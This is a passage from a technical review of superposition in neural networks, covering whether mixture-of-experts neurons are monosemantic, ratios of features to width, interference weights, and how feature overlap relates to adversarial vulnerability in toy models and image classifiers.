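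The probes favor the mixtures in two ways. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its score is the best of 1,024 candidates, while the score for the dense OLMo-7B is the best of 32. The filter in step 2 can also unbalance the data. If 90% of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95, unless the researchers rebalance the tokens after filtering.

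A successful one-neuron probe also shows only that the neuron identifies the probed concept among the tokens its expert receives. The neuron could also respond to concepts that weren't tested. The results are therefore good evidence that experts concentrate information about a concept in fewer neurons, but weaker evidence that each neuron represents a single concept.

Herbst and colleagues argue that sparse routing, not extra capacity, explains the difference. Their evidence is that OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total and seven times as many active per token. But OLMoE has about 1,049,000 expert neurons, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 neurons in the corresponding layers, so more neurons per feature could still explain the result.

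The widths of a single layer allow a rough test of the possible denominators:

| Model | Experts running | Width of one expert | Active width | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | – | 11,008 | 11,008 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 768 | 6,144 | 98,304 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 14,336 | 28,672 | 114,688 |

Mixtral has the largest width by every measure, but it scored noticeably lower than Qwen3, which has the smallest active width. If the models represent similar numbers of features, neither total nor active width predicts this order. The fraction of experts that run does predict it, although the models also differ in training data and methods.

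### Experts that serve unrelated features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied which features cause the router to choose an expert. They used OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per token. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, with 32,768 learned directions per layer for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raises the expert's score above the level needed for selection, and kept the 20 features whose effect was most specific to that expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

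An expert's 20 features should fall in one cluster if the expert served one coherent topic, and in about 16.6 clusters if the features were random. The averages were 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each in the deepest layer tested. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises and other injuries, to programming and scientific notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

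Comparing each expert with a single cluster is a strict test, because even a coherent topic such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. The random figure assumes that clusters are equal in size, and it would be lower if they were not. Still, the averages are so far above 1 that most experts evidently handle several topics. A test of gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens supports this, since most experts received text from scientific papers, code, legal documents and other sources in roughly the proportions in which it occurred.

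Routing can easily produce such mixtures because of how it computes scores. Wang and colleagues point out that tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, but tokens with different vectors can also get similar scores. OLMoE's router turns a token's vector of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so the vector can change along at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting the choice of experts.

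Sharing an expert may also be useful, because features that rarely occur together, such as those for bruises and diodes, would interfere less than features from one topic. Lasy and colleagues propose this as one reason for the mixed experts. They also propose load balancing, which can force the router to spread one topic over many experts when a training batch contains few topics. They did not measure interference.

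### Whether the two findings conflict

The neuron results and the routing results are compatible, because the first concern single neurons and the second concern whole experts. An expert with 1,000 neurons could have one neuron for bruises, another for diodes and another for programming symbols, so each neuron would represent one concept while the expert served many. The toy-model results concern a third property, the overlap of feature directions in an expert's weights, which can also be low when the expert's features are unrelated.

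Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar arrangement in six models. For text from each of several areas, such as medicine, mathematics and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that made the largest contributions to the layer's output. Two samples from the same area shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for different areas and about 6% by chance. Many of the specialized neurons were in experts that served several areas. Within those experts, the router still tended to favor the areas with more specialized neurons. This supports the distinction between neurons and experts, although a neuron that specializes in medicine may still respond to many medical concepts.

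Studies disagree about whole experts, however. Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to give each expert a one-sentence label, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues applied the same labeling method and got average scores of 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Herbst and colleagues took their positive examples from the tokens on which the expert had its largest effect, and used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Lasy and colleagues used any text in which the expert ran, made only 15% of the examples positive and required a closer match to the label. Always answering yes scores 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second. A short label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects well but miss most of its other uses. Longer descriptions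 that covered up to 45 features per expert scored 0.60 and 0.49.

Each expert in these models is a single neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the words each expert promotes and found that only about 15% of the experts were clearly about one thing, while 65% were moderately polysemantic. This doesn't support their description of the experts as monosemantic by construction. Very narrow experts and very sparse routing were therefore not enough to give each neuron a single concept. The models had at most 84 million parameters, so they may have had too few neurons for the features in their text.

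### Which width to divide by

The ratio of features to total width underestimates interference, because it assumes that the router splits the features perfectly among the experts. In the toy networks with 100 features and ten experts of width 10, this ratio was 1, but overlap was widespread.

The ratio of features to active width can instead overstate interference. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* describes a construction with one expert for every possible pair of features. For 100 features, with at most two active at once, that means 4,950 experts of width 2. If an expert's score is the sum of the strengths of its two features, the highest score always goes to an expert that represents every active feature. That expert has a dimension for each of its features, so there is no interference, even though the ratio of features to active width is 50.

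The results favor a local ratio, calculated for each expert as the number of features present in the inputs it receives divided by its width. The layer's ratio is the average over experts, weighted by how often each runs. When one expert runs at a time and all have the same width, this average lies between the ratios based on total and active width. If the router divides the d features evenly among the E experts without overlap, each expert receives d/E of them, and the local ratio equals d divided by the total width. If every expert receives every feature, it equals d divided by the active width. For the toy networks with ten experts, the local ratio must lie between 1 and 10, and the routing statistics suggest that it was well above 1.

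The local ratio still doesn't account for how often an expert's features occur together, which matters if experts do combine topics that rarely appear together. It also doesn't cover the residual stream, which needs its own ratio. Adding experts to OLMoE gives the layer more neurons but leaves the residual stream at 2,048 dimensions. No published study appears to have measured the local ratio in a language model and compared it with cross-talk, so the argument for it relies on the toy models and on how routing works.

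## Measurements in trained networks

The features of a trained network are unknown, so any test of the ratio needs a substitute that researchers can count. For a language model, the simplest substitute is the vocabulary. The model's output matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. The rows therefore act as directions for a known set of features.

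### Tokens as features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses this substitute to compare its toy results with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper concludes that these models are in strong superposition, because every token's row had a nonzero length and the vocabularies are far larger than the models' widths.

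This is a weaker criterion than in the paper's toy models, where a feature counted as represented only if its direction was longer than 1/2. The paper suggests that a language model's training objective may favor nonzero rows. A token with a row of zeros would always score zero, even in contexts where it is implausible and a nonzero row could give it a very low score.

The researchers scaled all the rows to length one and averaged the squared overlaps. The averages fell roughly as 1/m, but the researchers did not fit a line because the data were so noisy. Random directions would give the same result, so this trend is not evidence that training arranged the rows well.

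It is also weak evidence about the ratio. If the vocabulary stays the same, doubling the width halves the number of tokens per dimension, so width and ratio change together. At such high ratios, the minimum overlap depends almost entirely on width.

The paper also measured each model's loss on four collections of text. It fitted the formula

loss = C/m^α + constant

with the same C and α for every model and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constants are needed because some uncertainty about the next token would remain at any width. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. This is close to the 50% that the toy models predict when most of the loss comes from overlap.

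Wider models also have more layers and more parameters, so the agreement does not show that overlap is the cause. For Chinchilla, another set of language models, the paper estimates that the number of parameters grows with width m as m^2.52. A model twice as wide therefore has about 5.7 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as many layers. The part of the loss that depends on model size falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, or as m^−0.88. Any theory that explains the loss in terms of parameters would therefore predict nearly the same width exponent, with or without overlap.

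The overlap measurement also covers only the output matrix, which does not show how crowded the earlier layers are. Tokens are at best some of a model's features. According to the paper, some of the loss probably comes from processing in the earlier layers. The paper argues that this part would fall at a similar rate if models balance depth and width well, but it does not measure this part separately from the rest of the loss.

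### Depth against width

Trading depth for width at a fixed number of parameters can separate the effect of width from that of size. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, with 152 configurations of small transformers at 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. The depth with the lowest loss grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grew only as the power 0.27. With ten times as many parameters, the best depth would therefore be about 2.9 times as large and the best width about 1.9 times as large.

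If width were all that mattered, the shallowest model would do best at every budget. The result supports the view that a width exponent estimated from ordinary model families also includes the effect of depth. The experiment does not test whether overlap in the output matrix causes the loss, because these models predict single bytes. There are only 256 possible outputs, so any model at least 256 wide has a dimension for every output.

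Sun and colleagues measured a different kind of overlap, based on how strongly and in what directions the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. They averaged these responses over many inputs and summarized them in one number, F, which is large if the responses are strong or concentrated in a few directions. Within each budget of 10 million parameters or more, F and the loss had a correlation of at least 0.95. At budgets of 1 million and 1.6 million, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06. Since F combines the strength of responses with their overlap, even the high correlations don't show that overlap was responsible.

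In a toy experiment from the same paper, every network compressed 1,000 features into two dimensions, so the ratio stayed fixed. Only the number of training examples varied, from three to 40,000. F and the loss on new data rose and fell together, both peaking at 500 examples. With 40,000 examples, F was low again, but the network still did slightly worse than always outputting the average of its training data. A low F can therefore mean that the network has stopped responding to its input rather than separated the features.

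### Effective features in small trained networks

There is no ready-made list of features inside a network like the vocabulary, so *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses ψ, the effective number of directions in a sparse autoencoder's output divided by the layer's width. Some of the tasks it studies are simple enough to suggest what that number of directions should be.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* studied transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. A tool called Tracr compiled some of them from written programs, and the others learned the task through ordinary training. The researchers then compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. They found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model started with 45 dimensions and still worked as they reduced it towards 12, which raised ψ from about 0.3 to 1. Below 12 dimensions,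 the number of effective features fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance worsened and then collapsed.

In this case, pressure predicts damage well, with a threshold close to one feature per dimension. The paper's explanation is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so features can't share dimensions as rare ones can. Packing is less informative, because ψ stayed near 1 at the width where the model worked and at smaller widths where it was failing. It stayed there because the network dropped features instead of overlapping them.

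Another experiment kept the width and the task fixed and varied dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. The networks computed the parity of small groups of bits and had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons. More dropout steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to half, with the largest effect in narrow networks. The researchers propose that a network has to spread each feature over several neurons to protect it from dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Neurons may then become more polysemantic while ψ falls. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may instead have failed to learn some features.

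ψ can also change during training. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The researchers tracked a network learning addition modulo 53 and saw the number of effective features drop sharply just as it began to generalize. The count had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity based on the shape of the loss around it. Both quantities declined over the training run, so a high correlation is not surprising. The width and the task stayed the same throughout, so d/m could not have predicted the drop.

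### Profiles across layers

The paper also applied ψ to Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. The MLP blocks had the most effective features and the attention blocks the fewest, with the residual stream in between. With depth, the number of effective features peaked in an early MLP block, fell in the middle layers, rose again and then fell at the end.

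The height of the peak is uncertain. A figure caption gives about 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron, while the text gives 5,600 for the same block. The ratio also depends on which width is used. Twenty features per neuron implies a width of about 500, which matches the 512 dimensions of the block's output but not the 2,048 neurons inside it. With 5,600 effective features, ψ would be 11 for the output and 2.7 for the neurons.

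The paper likens this profile to a 2019 finding by Ansuini and colleagues that the intrinsic dimension of activations in image classifiers rises in the early layers and then falls. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally, and it can differ greatly from other effective counts. If a layer's activations lie evenly around a circle, their intrinsic dimension is 1 and the participation ratio of their covariance is 2, but a sparse autoencoder may use a dozen directions to cover the circle. Similar profiles therefore don't show that the measures track the same thing, and six layers give few points for comparing the profiles.

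The comparison also provides no evidence about interference, because the researchers did not measure it layer by layer. An early MLP block could have the most features per dimension and still have little interference if few of those features are active at once.

### Local overload in three language models

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, comes closer to a direct test, because it calculates both a ratio of load to capacity and a measure of interference. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The method has five steps:

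1. Collect about 200,000 activation vectors from one layer, using encyclopedia articles, web pages and code, and group them into 128 clusters of similar vectors.
2. In each of 40 clusters, learn a dictionary of 256 directions that can rebuild the activations as sparse sums.
3. Calculate the load, which is the participation ratio of the directions' strengths on one token, averaged over tokens.
4. Calculate the capacity, which is an effective count of the ways in which changing those strengths would affect the model's next-token loss. It is the participation ratio of a matrix built from the gradients of the loss.
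5. Divide the load by the capacity to get the "jamming index".

The load is an effective count of the directions active on one token, so the index is closer to k/m than to d/m. For the interference, Javidnia adds up the squared overlaps between all pairs of directions in the dictionary. Each pair has a weight that is larger if the gradients for its two directions tend to vary together. The index and the interference had the following correlations across the 40 clusters:

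| Model | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | −0.08 |

With 40 clusters, a correlation must be above about 0.31 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The index meets this threshold in four of the six Llama layers and in neither of the other models. The correlation for layer 16 of Llama hardly changed when Javidnia repeated the later steps with different random seeds, so it doesn't depend on the seeds used in one run.

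Even the positive results partly reflect the method. Before measuring overlap, Javidnia projects the 256 directions onto a number of dimensions equal to the capacity, rounded up. If the capacity falls from 32 to 16 and the load stays the same, the index doubles and the lowest possible mean squared overlap rises from 0.027 to 0.059. This should produce some correlation between the index and overlap even if the load had no effect on interference, which makes the lack of correlation in Qwen and Gemma more informative.

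Javidnia also derives a minimum interference for selected clusters of directions. This minimum was above zero in 35 of the 40 clusters for Llama, 38 for Qwen and all 40 for Gemma, and the measured interference was never below it. But the minimum follows from the same mathematics as the Welch bound, so the measurements had to satisfy it whether or not the index works. None of these tests removed or changed a feature to see whether the overlap damaged the model's predictions.

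### When one dictionary supplies both numbers

Studies that take both their feature count and their overlaps from one learned dictionary have a further problem, because a larger dictionary raises both the ratio and the minimum mean squared overlap even when the network is the same. For a layer with 512 dimensions, a dictionary of 1,024 directions has a ratio of 2 and a mean squared overlap of at least 0.00098. A dictionary of 32,768 directions has a ratio of 64 and a mean squared overlap of at least 0.00192.

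Splitting one feature into several similar directions has the same effect. Two such directions with an overlap of 0.9 add one to the feature count and contribute a squared overlap of 0.81. If this happens more in some layers than in others, the layers with more counted features will appear to have more interference, even if the network's own features don't overlap.

An autoencoder with too strong a penalty omits weak features, which may suffer most from cross-talk. The layer will then seem less crowded and less affected by interference than it is. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* warns that an autoencoder can also contain directions that the network does not use in its computation.

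Using the same settings for every network makes their feature counts easier to compare, but does not make the count and the overlap independent. When Javidnia varied the dictionary size from 128 to 512 directions, the correlation in Llama's layer 16 ranged from 0.42 to 0.66. The result holds across these sizes, but all the dictionaries came from the same method. Javidnia also replaced learned directions with random ones as a control in other parts of the paper, but not for this correlation.

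A better test would take at least one of the two numbers from something other than the dictionary, such as the model's loss.

### Interference weights

Research at Anthropic on interference weights uses the loss in this way. If one part of a network writes feature j along one direction and a later part reads feature i along another, the inner product of the two directions determines how strongly j affects i. This inner product is called a virtual weight because the network does not store it separately. When many features pass through a narrow layer, the network can't set each virtual weight independently, and some end up large but serve no purpose.

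Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) illustrate this with the standard toy model in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they call very preliminary. The network has 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. Its task is to output every feature unchanged, so ideally each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others. The virtual weight between two different features is the overlap of their directions. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the other weights were unrelated to those in the first network.

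They consider two definitions of interference:

- The difference between the actual weight and the one the network would have if it had enough dimensions for every feature.
- The whole weight, if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference.

The definitions can give different results for the same weight. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the weight is useful because removing it would raise the loss.

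The size of a weight is not enough to identify interference either. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features and 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens has about 16.8 million virtual weights by itself, but the model stores only about 2.1 million numbers for it. To find features in the MLP block, the researchers trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the block's output from its input. With these features included, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its 2.9 million parameters.

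The study measures a virtual weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing the weight. The study counts a weight as interference if it has no appreciable effect or if removing it lowers the loss.

For example, the model splits the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" into several tokens, and the correct token after "IN" is "E". On the direct path, however, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, but the harm is small because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions". The weight's effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

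The researchers estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Nearly 48% were helpful on average and about 13% had no effect at all. This leaves about 40% that were harmful on average, although the sign is uncertain for many of them. Removing the least effective weights from the whole model had the following cost:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
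| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.3% from its value of about 3.33 nats at the end of training. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%.

Harmful weights were never among the most effective. In each of the six groups of weights the study examined, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. This is what one would expect, since training corrects a weight more strongly the more harm it does.

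These results show that interference weights are common in this model and that most do little damage individually, but not how much damage interference does in total. The removal experiment ranked weights by effectiveness, so it removed weak helpful weights along with weak harmful ones. Estimating the total would require finding the harmful weights and removing them all at once, but measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation, even in a model this small.

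The evidence from the direct path is especially useful because it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. The path's inputs and outputs are tokens, and harm is measured as an increase in the model's loss. But the Transformer Circuits Thread study covers only one model at one width, with 16 tokens per dimension. Repeating it at several widths with the same vocabulary and data would show whether harmful weights become more common or more damaging as that ratio rises.

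### Graph networks

Researchers can also do without learned dictionaries in artificial tasks, where they can label the relevant concepts themselves. Pertl and colleagues took this approach with graph networks, in which each node repeatedly combines its own activations with those of its neighbors. The network then pools all the nodes into one vector that describes the whole graph.

In one task, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes, most of which had one of 16 types. The network had to report every type that occurred on two neighboring nodes. The researchers varied the width of the last hidden layer and calculated the Superposition Index, the number of learned concepts divided by the effective rank of their directions. As the layer widened, the index fell at first, rose again at a width of about 16, where the layer had one dimension per concept, and then kept falling. It would have fallen steadily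 if crowding depended only on width.

The peak tended to occur where the number of learned concepts stopped growing. Pertl and colleagues suggest that around this width, the network uses its extra dimensions to learn more concepts instead of separating those it already has. The number of features in the ratio therefore changes along with the layer's capacity. Guo and colleagues' toy networks behaved similarly, with the densest packing near the width at which they first represented every feature. In the graph networks, concepts in the pooled vector were eventually almost as well separated as possible, but those in individual nodes often overlapped about as much as random directions.

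In a second task, the network had to recognize combinations of cycles of three, four, five and six nodes. There were four concepts and 16 dimensions, so the ratio was 1/4. Even so, the directions of different cycles were often almost parallel. The table gives the share of trained networks in which at least one pair had a cosine above 0.9 in magnitude, for three common designs that pool nodes by averaging:

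| Design | In individual nodes | In the pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 1.1% |

Overlap was most common between cycles of similar length, such as triangles and squares. Pertl and colleagues explain that a graph network detects cycles by passing information along short paths, and that detectors for similar cycles share many of these paths. The overlap therefore comes from how the network computes, not from a lack of dimensions. Accuracy could still be high because later stages could use the remaining differences between the directions.

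Some networks used far fewer dimensions than they had. On the chain task, the pooled vectors sometimes spanned fewer dimensions than the number of learned concepts, even when the layer was wide enough for all of them. This happened partly because the final ReLU permanently set some coordinates to zero. A version that lets small negative values through left far fewer coordinates stuck at zero. In such a network, the layer's width overstates its capacity, so the effective number of dimensions in use would be a better denominator for the ratio of features to capacity.

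### Small vision models

Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, try to measure interference without counting features. They train an image classifier with a function called SoLU inserted into each block. SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, which strengthens the largest activations and suppresses the rest. This makes features spread weakly over many neurons hard to use. The researchers interpret a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the original design relied on interference.

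On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks with MobileNetV2 or MobileNetV3 blocks, which expand the number of channels before filtering the image. It fell by only about 1% in networks with ConvNeXt blocks, which filter first. The researchers propose that filtering at the block's input width reduces interference, which they consider especially harmful in models with fewer than 1.5 million parameters.

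SoLU changes more than interference, so it may disrupt some designs for reasons unrelated to how many features share a dimension. For instance, changing how activations were normalized reduced the accuracy loss of the MobileNet blocks to 17%.

The study's measurements of overlap also fit poorly with its interpretation. Without SoLU, most channels in the MobileNetV3 version had nearly orthogonal activation patterns, although this was one of the designs that lost the most accuracy. With SoLU, which was supposed to suppress interference, the patterns became more alike. Hollard and colleagues did not estimate the number of features, so the results can't show whether the sensitive designs had a higher ratio of features to capacity.

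### Similarity between networks

Comparing two networks offers another indirect way to detect crowding. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analyze common similarity scores, some of which check whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Suppose both networks represent the same d uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, but along independent random directions. The expected score is then approximately

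m / (m + d)

or 1/(1 + d/m), so it depends only on the ratio. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the score is about 0.09, although the networks represent exactly the same features. Simulations with random directions closely matched the predictions.

A low score does not mean that either network has lost information. In simulations with sparse features, the researchers trained decoders to recover the features from the compressed activations. The score for the raw activations fell as the ratio rose, but when the researchers replaced one network's activations with its recovered features, the score stayed near 1 as long as the width was large enough for recovery.

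Inverting the formula would give an estimate of the ratio without counting features. In real networks, however, a low score could also mean that the networks represent different features. In the simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair was more compressed. Networks trained on similar data may also arrange their features in similar ways, which would raise the score and make the estimated ratio too low.

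In pretrained vision and language models, the paper found higher similarity between networks when it compared sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. Superposition would produce this result, but the comparison again depends on the autoencoders. If they omit features that only one of the networks represents, that will also make the networks look more alike.

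## Adversarial vulnerability and forgetting

Most of the measurements so far concern overlap, or errors on inputs like those in the training data. Overlap may do more damage in an adversarial attack, where someone deliberately flips the network's output by making a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. It may also do more damage when training on a new task destroys the network's ability to do an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If crowding causes either kind of damage, the ratio of features to capacity should help predict it.

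### How overlap helps an attacker

Only a few features are active on ordinary inputs, so interference usually stays small. But an attacker can change many features at once, each by a tiny amount and in whichever direction pushes the target feature's readout the way the attacker wants.

In the toy model, changing the feature strengths by small amounts δⱼ changes the readout of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, by the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)δⱼ. If the whole change can have a length of at most ε, the best attack makes each δⱼ proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ. The readout then changes by

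ε √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

where the sum includes feature i itself. For r evenly spread directions of length one, this equals ε√(r/m). With one feature per dimension, the readout changes by ε. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, it changes by about 2.2ε.

Sparsity doesn't appear in the formula, because the attacker chooses which features to change. Packing should therefore predict vulnerability to attack more reliably than it predicts cross-talk on ordinary inputs. However, the formula leaves out the bias and the ReLU, which can completely block a small push on an inactive feature.

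### Attacks on toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Attacks that followed the gradient of the loss worked poorly on very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature, as above, and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

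Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The features were active on every input in one network and on only 10% of inputs in the sparsest. Vulnerability and packing correlated at about 0.99 under the calculated attacks. Vulnerability also rose with packing overall under a gradient attack on the total reconstruction error, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip.

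The pressure d/m was 5 in all 30 networks, so it could not have predicted any of these differences. The researchers changed the packing only indirectly, by changing how often features were active, which also changed the inputs they attacked.

Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs, can change the packing without changing the source of the data. When Gorton and Lewis trained toy models this way, both packing and vulnerability fell, and in one comparison the average overlap was about half that of a normally trained network. But these networks were often more robust than expected from their packing. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others. Because adversarial training is designed to reduce vulnerability, the experiment can't show that lower packing caused the drop in vulnerability.

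### Changing the ratio directly

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) varies the ratio directly. Its small network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into m numbers and has to output the class with the most evidence. The classes serve as the features. The correct answer is easy to recalculate after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

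The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to derive the most effective change to the input. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

With more classes than dimensions, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classified correctly fell steeply:

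| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

This is the clearest evidence that the ratio predicts vulnerability, but the ratio is not enough by itself, since accuracy at three classes per dimension differs by 28 percentage points between the two widths. Adding classes may also make the task easier to attack for reasons other than crowding. At one class per dimension, for example, accuracy is lower with five classes than with two, although neither case requires overlap. That difference is small compared with the drop to 11.1%, but it would be cleaner to fix the number of classes and vary only the width.

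The ratio also can't predict whether an attack on one network will work on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, keeping the ratio fixed and varying only the correlations in the data. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement of features. The similarity of the two networks' feature overlaps predicted transfer.

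### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also ran the cleaner test, on image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and varied its width while keeping the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each color value by at most 2 steps out of 255:

| Width | Classes per dimension | Average size of overlap | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
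|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The ratio predicts overlap here but hardly predicts accuracy under attack. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack at width 2 and about 15% at width 10. By this measure, the width-2 network, which had the highest ratio, was slightly more robust.

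The researchers instead argue from the same experiment that adversarial vulnerability is not just a general effect of reduced capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Their argument is reasonable, but removing the crowding from this layer did not protect the network. The attacks may exploit overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or something unrelated to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

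The ratio was better at predicting the form of an attack. For instance, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between class directions predicted. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.16 at width 10 and 0.89 at width 2. Some of this increase may come from the small width itself, since activations in a two-dimensional layer can move in few independent directions.

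A wide layer can also become crowded. Removing the inserted layer and increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that contained 95% of the activations' variance from 29 to 6, although the layer still had 384 dimensions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The number of dimensions in use was therefore a better guide than the layer's width, but weight decay may also have changed the network in other ways.

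Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which they interpret as less superposition. However, a network's activations could also be easier to reconstruct because it represents fewer features or because the activations vary along fewer directions, even if none of its features overlap.

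In the last stage, the same autoencoders had about 126 active directions per clean image, 128 per image after a one-step attack, and 351 after an attack with many gradient steps. The large increase fits the idea that strong attacks push many features at once, but it could also occur because attacked images differ from the autoencoders' training images.

### When adversarial training adds features

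If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this prediction by measuring ψ, the number of effective features per neuron, estimated from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the attack strength, the networks' widths and the number of classes, which ranged from two to ten.

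The width of a given layer did not change with adversarial training, so ψ rose or fell in proportion to the number of effective features:

| Networks | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Simple networks, two classes | Usually rose, to as much as double |
| Simple networks, ten classes | Often fell, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons or filters | Fell, whatever the number of classes |
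| One hidden layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Rose to as much as four times the original |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of its width, deep layers | No longer rose |

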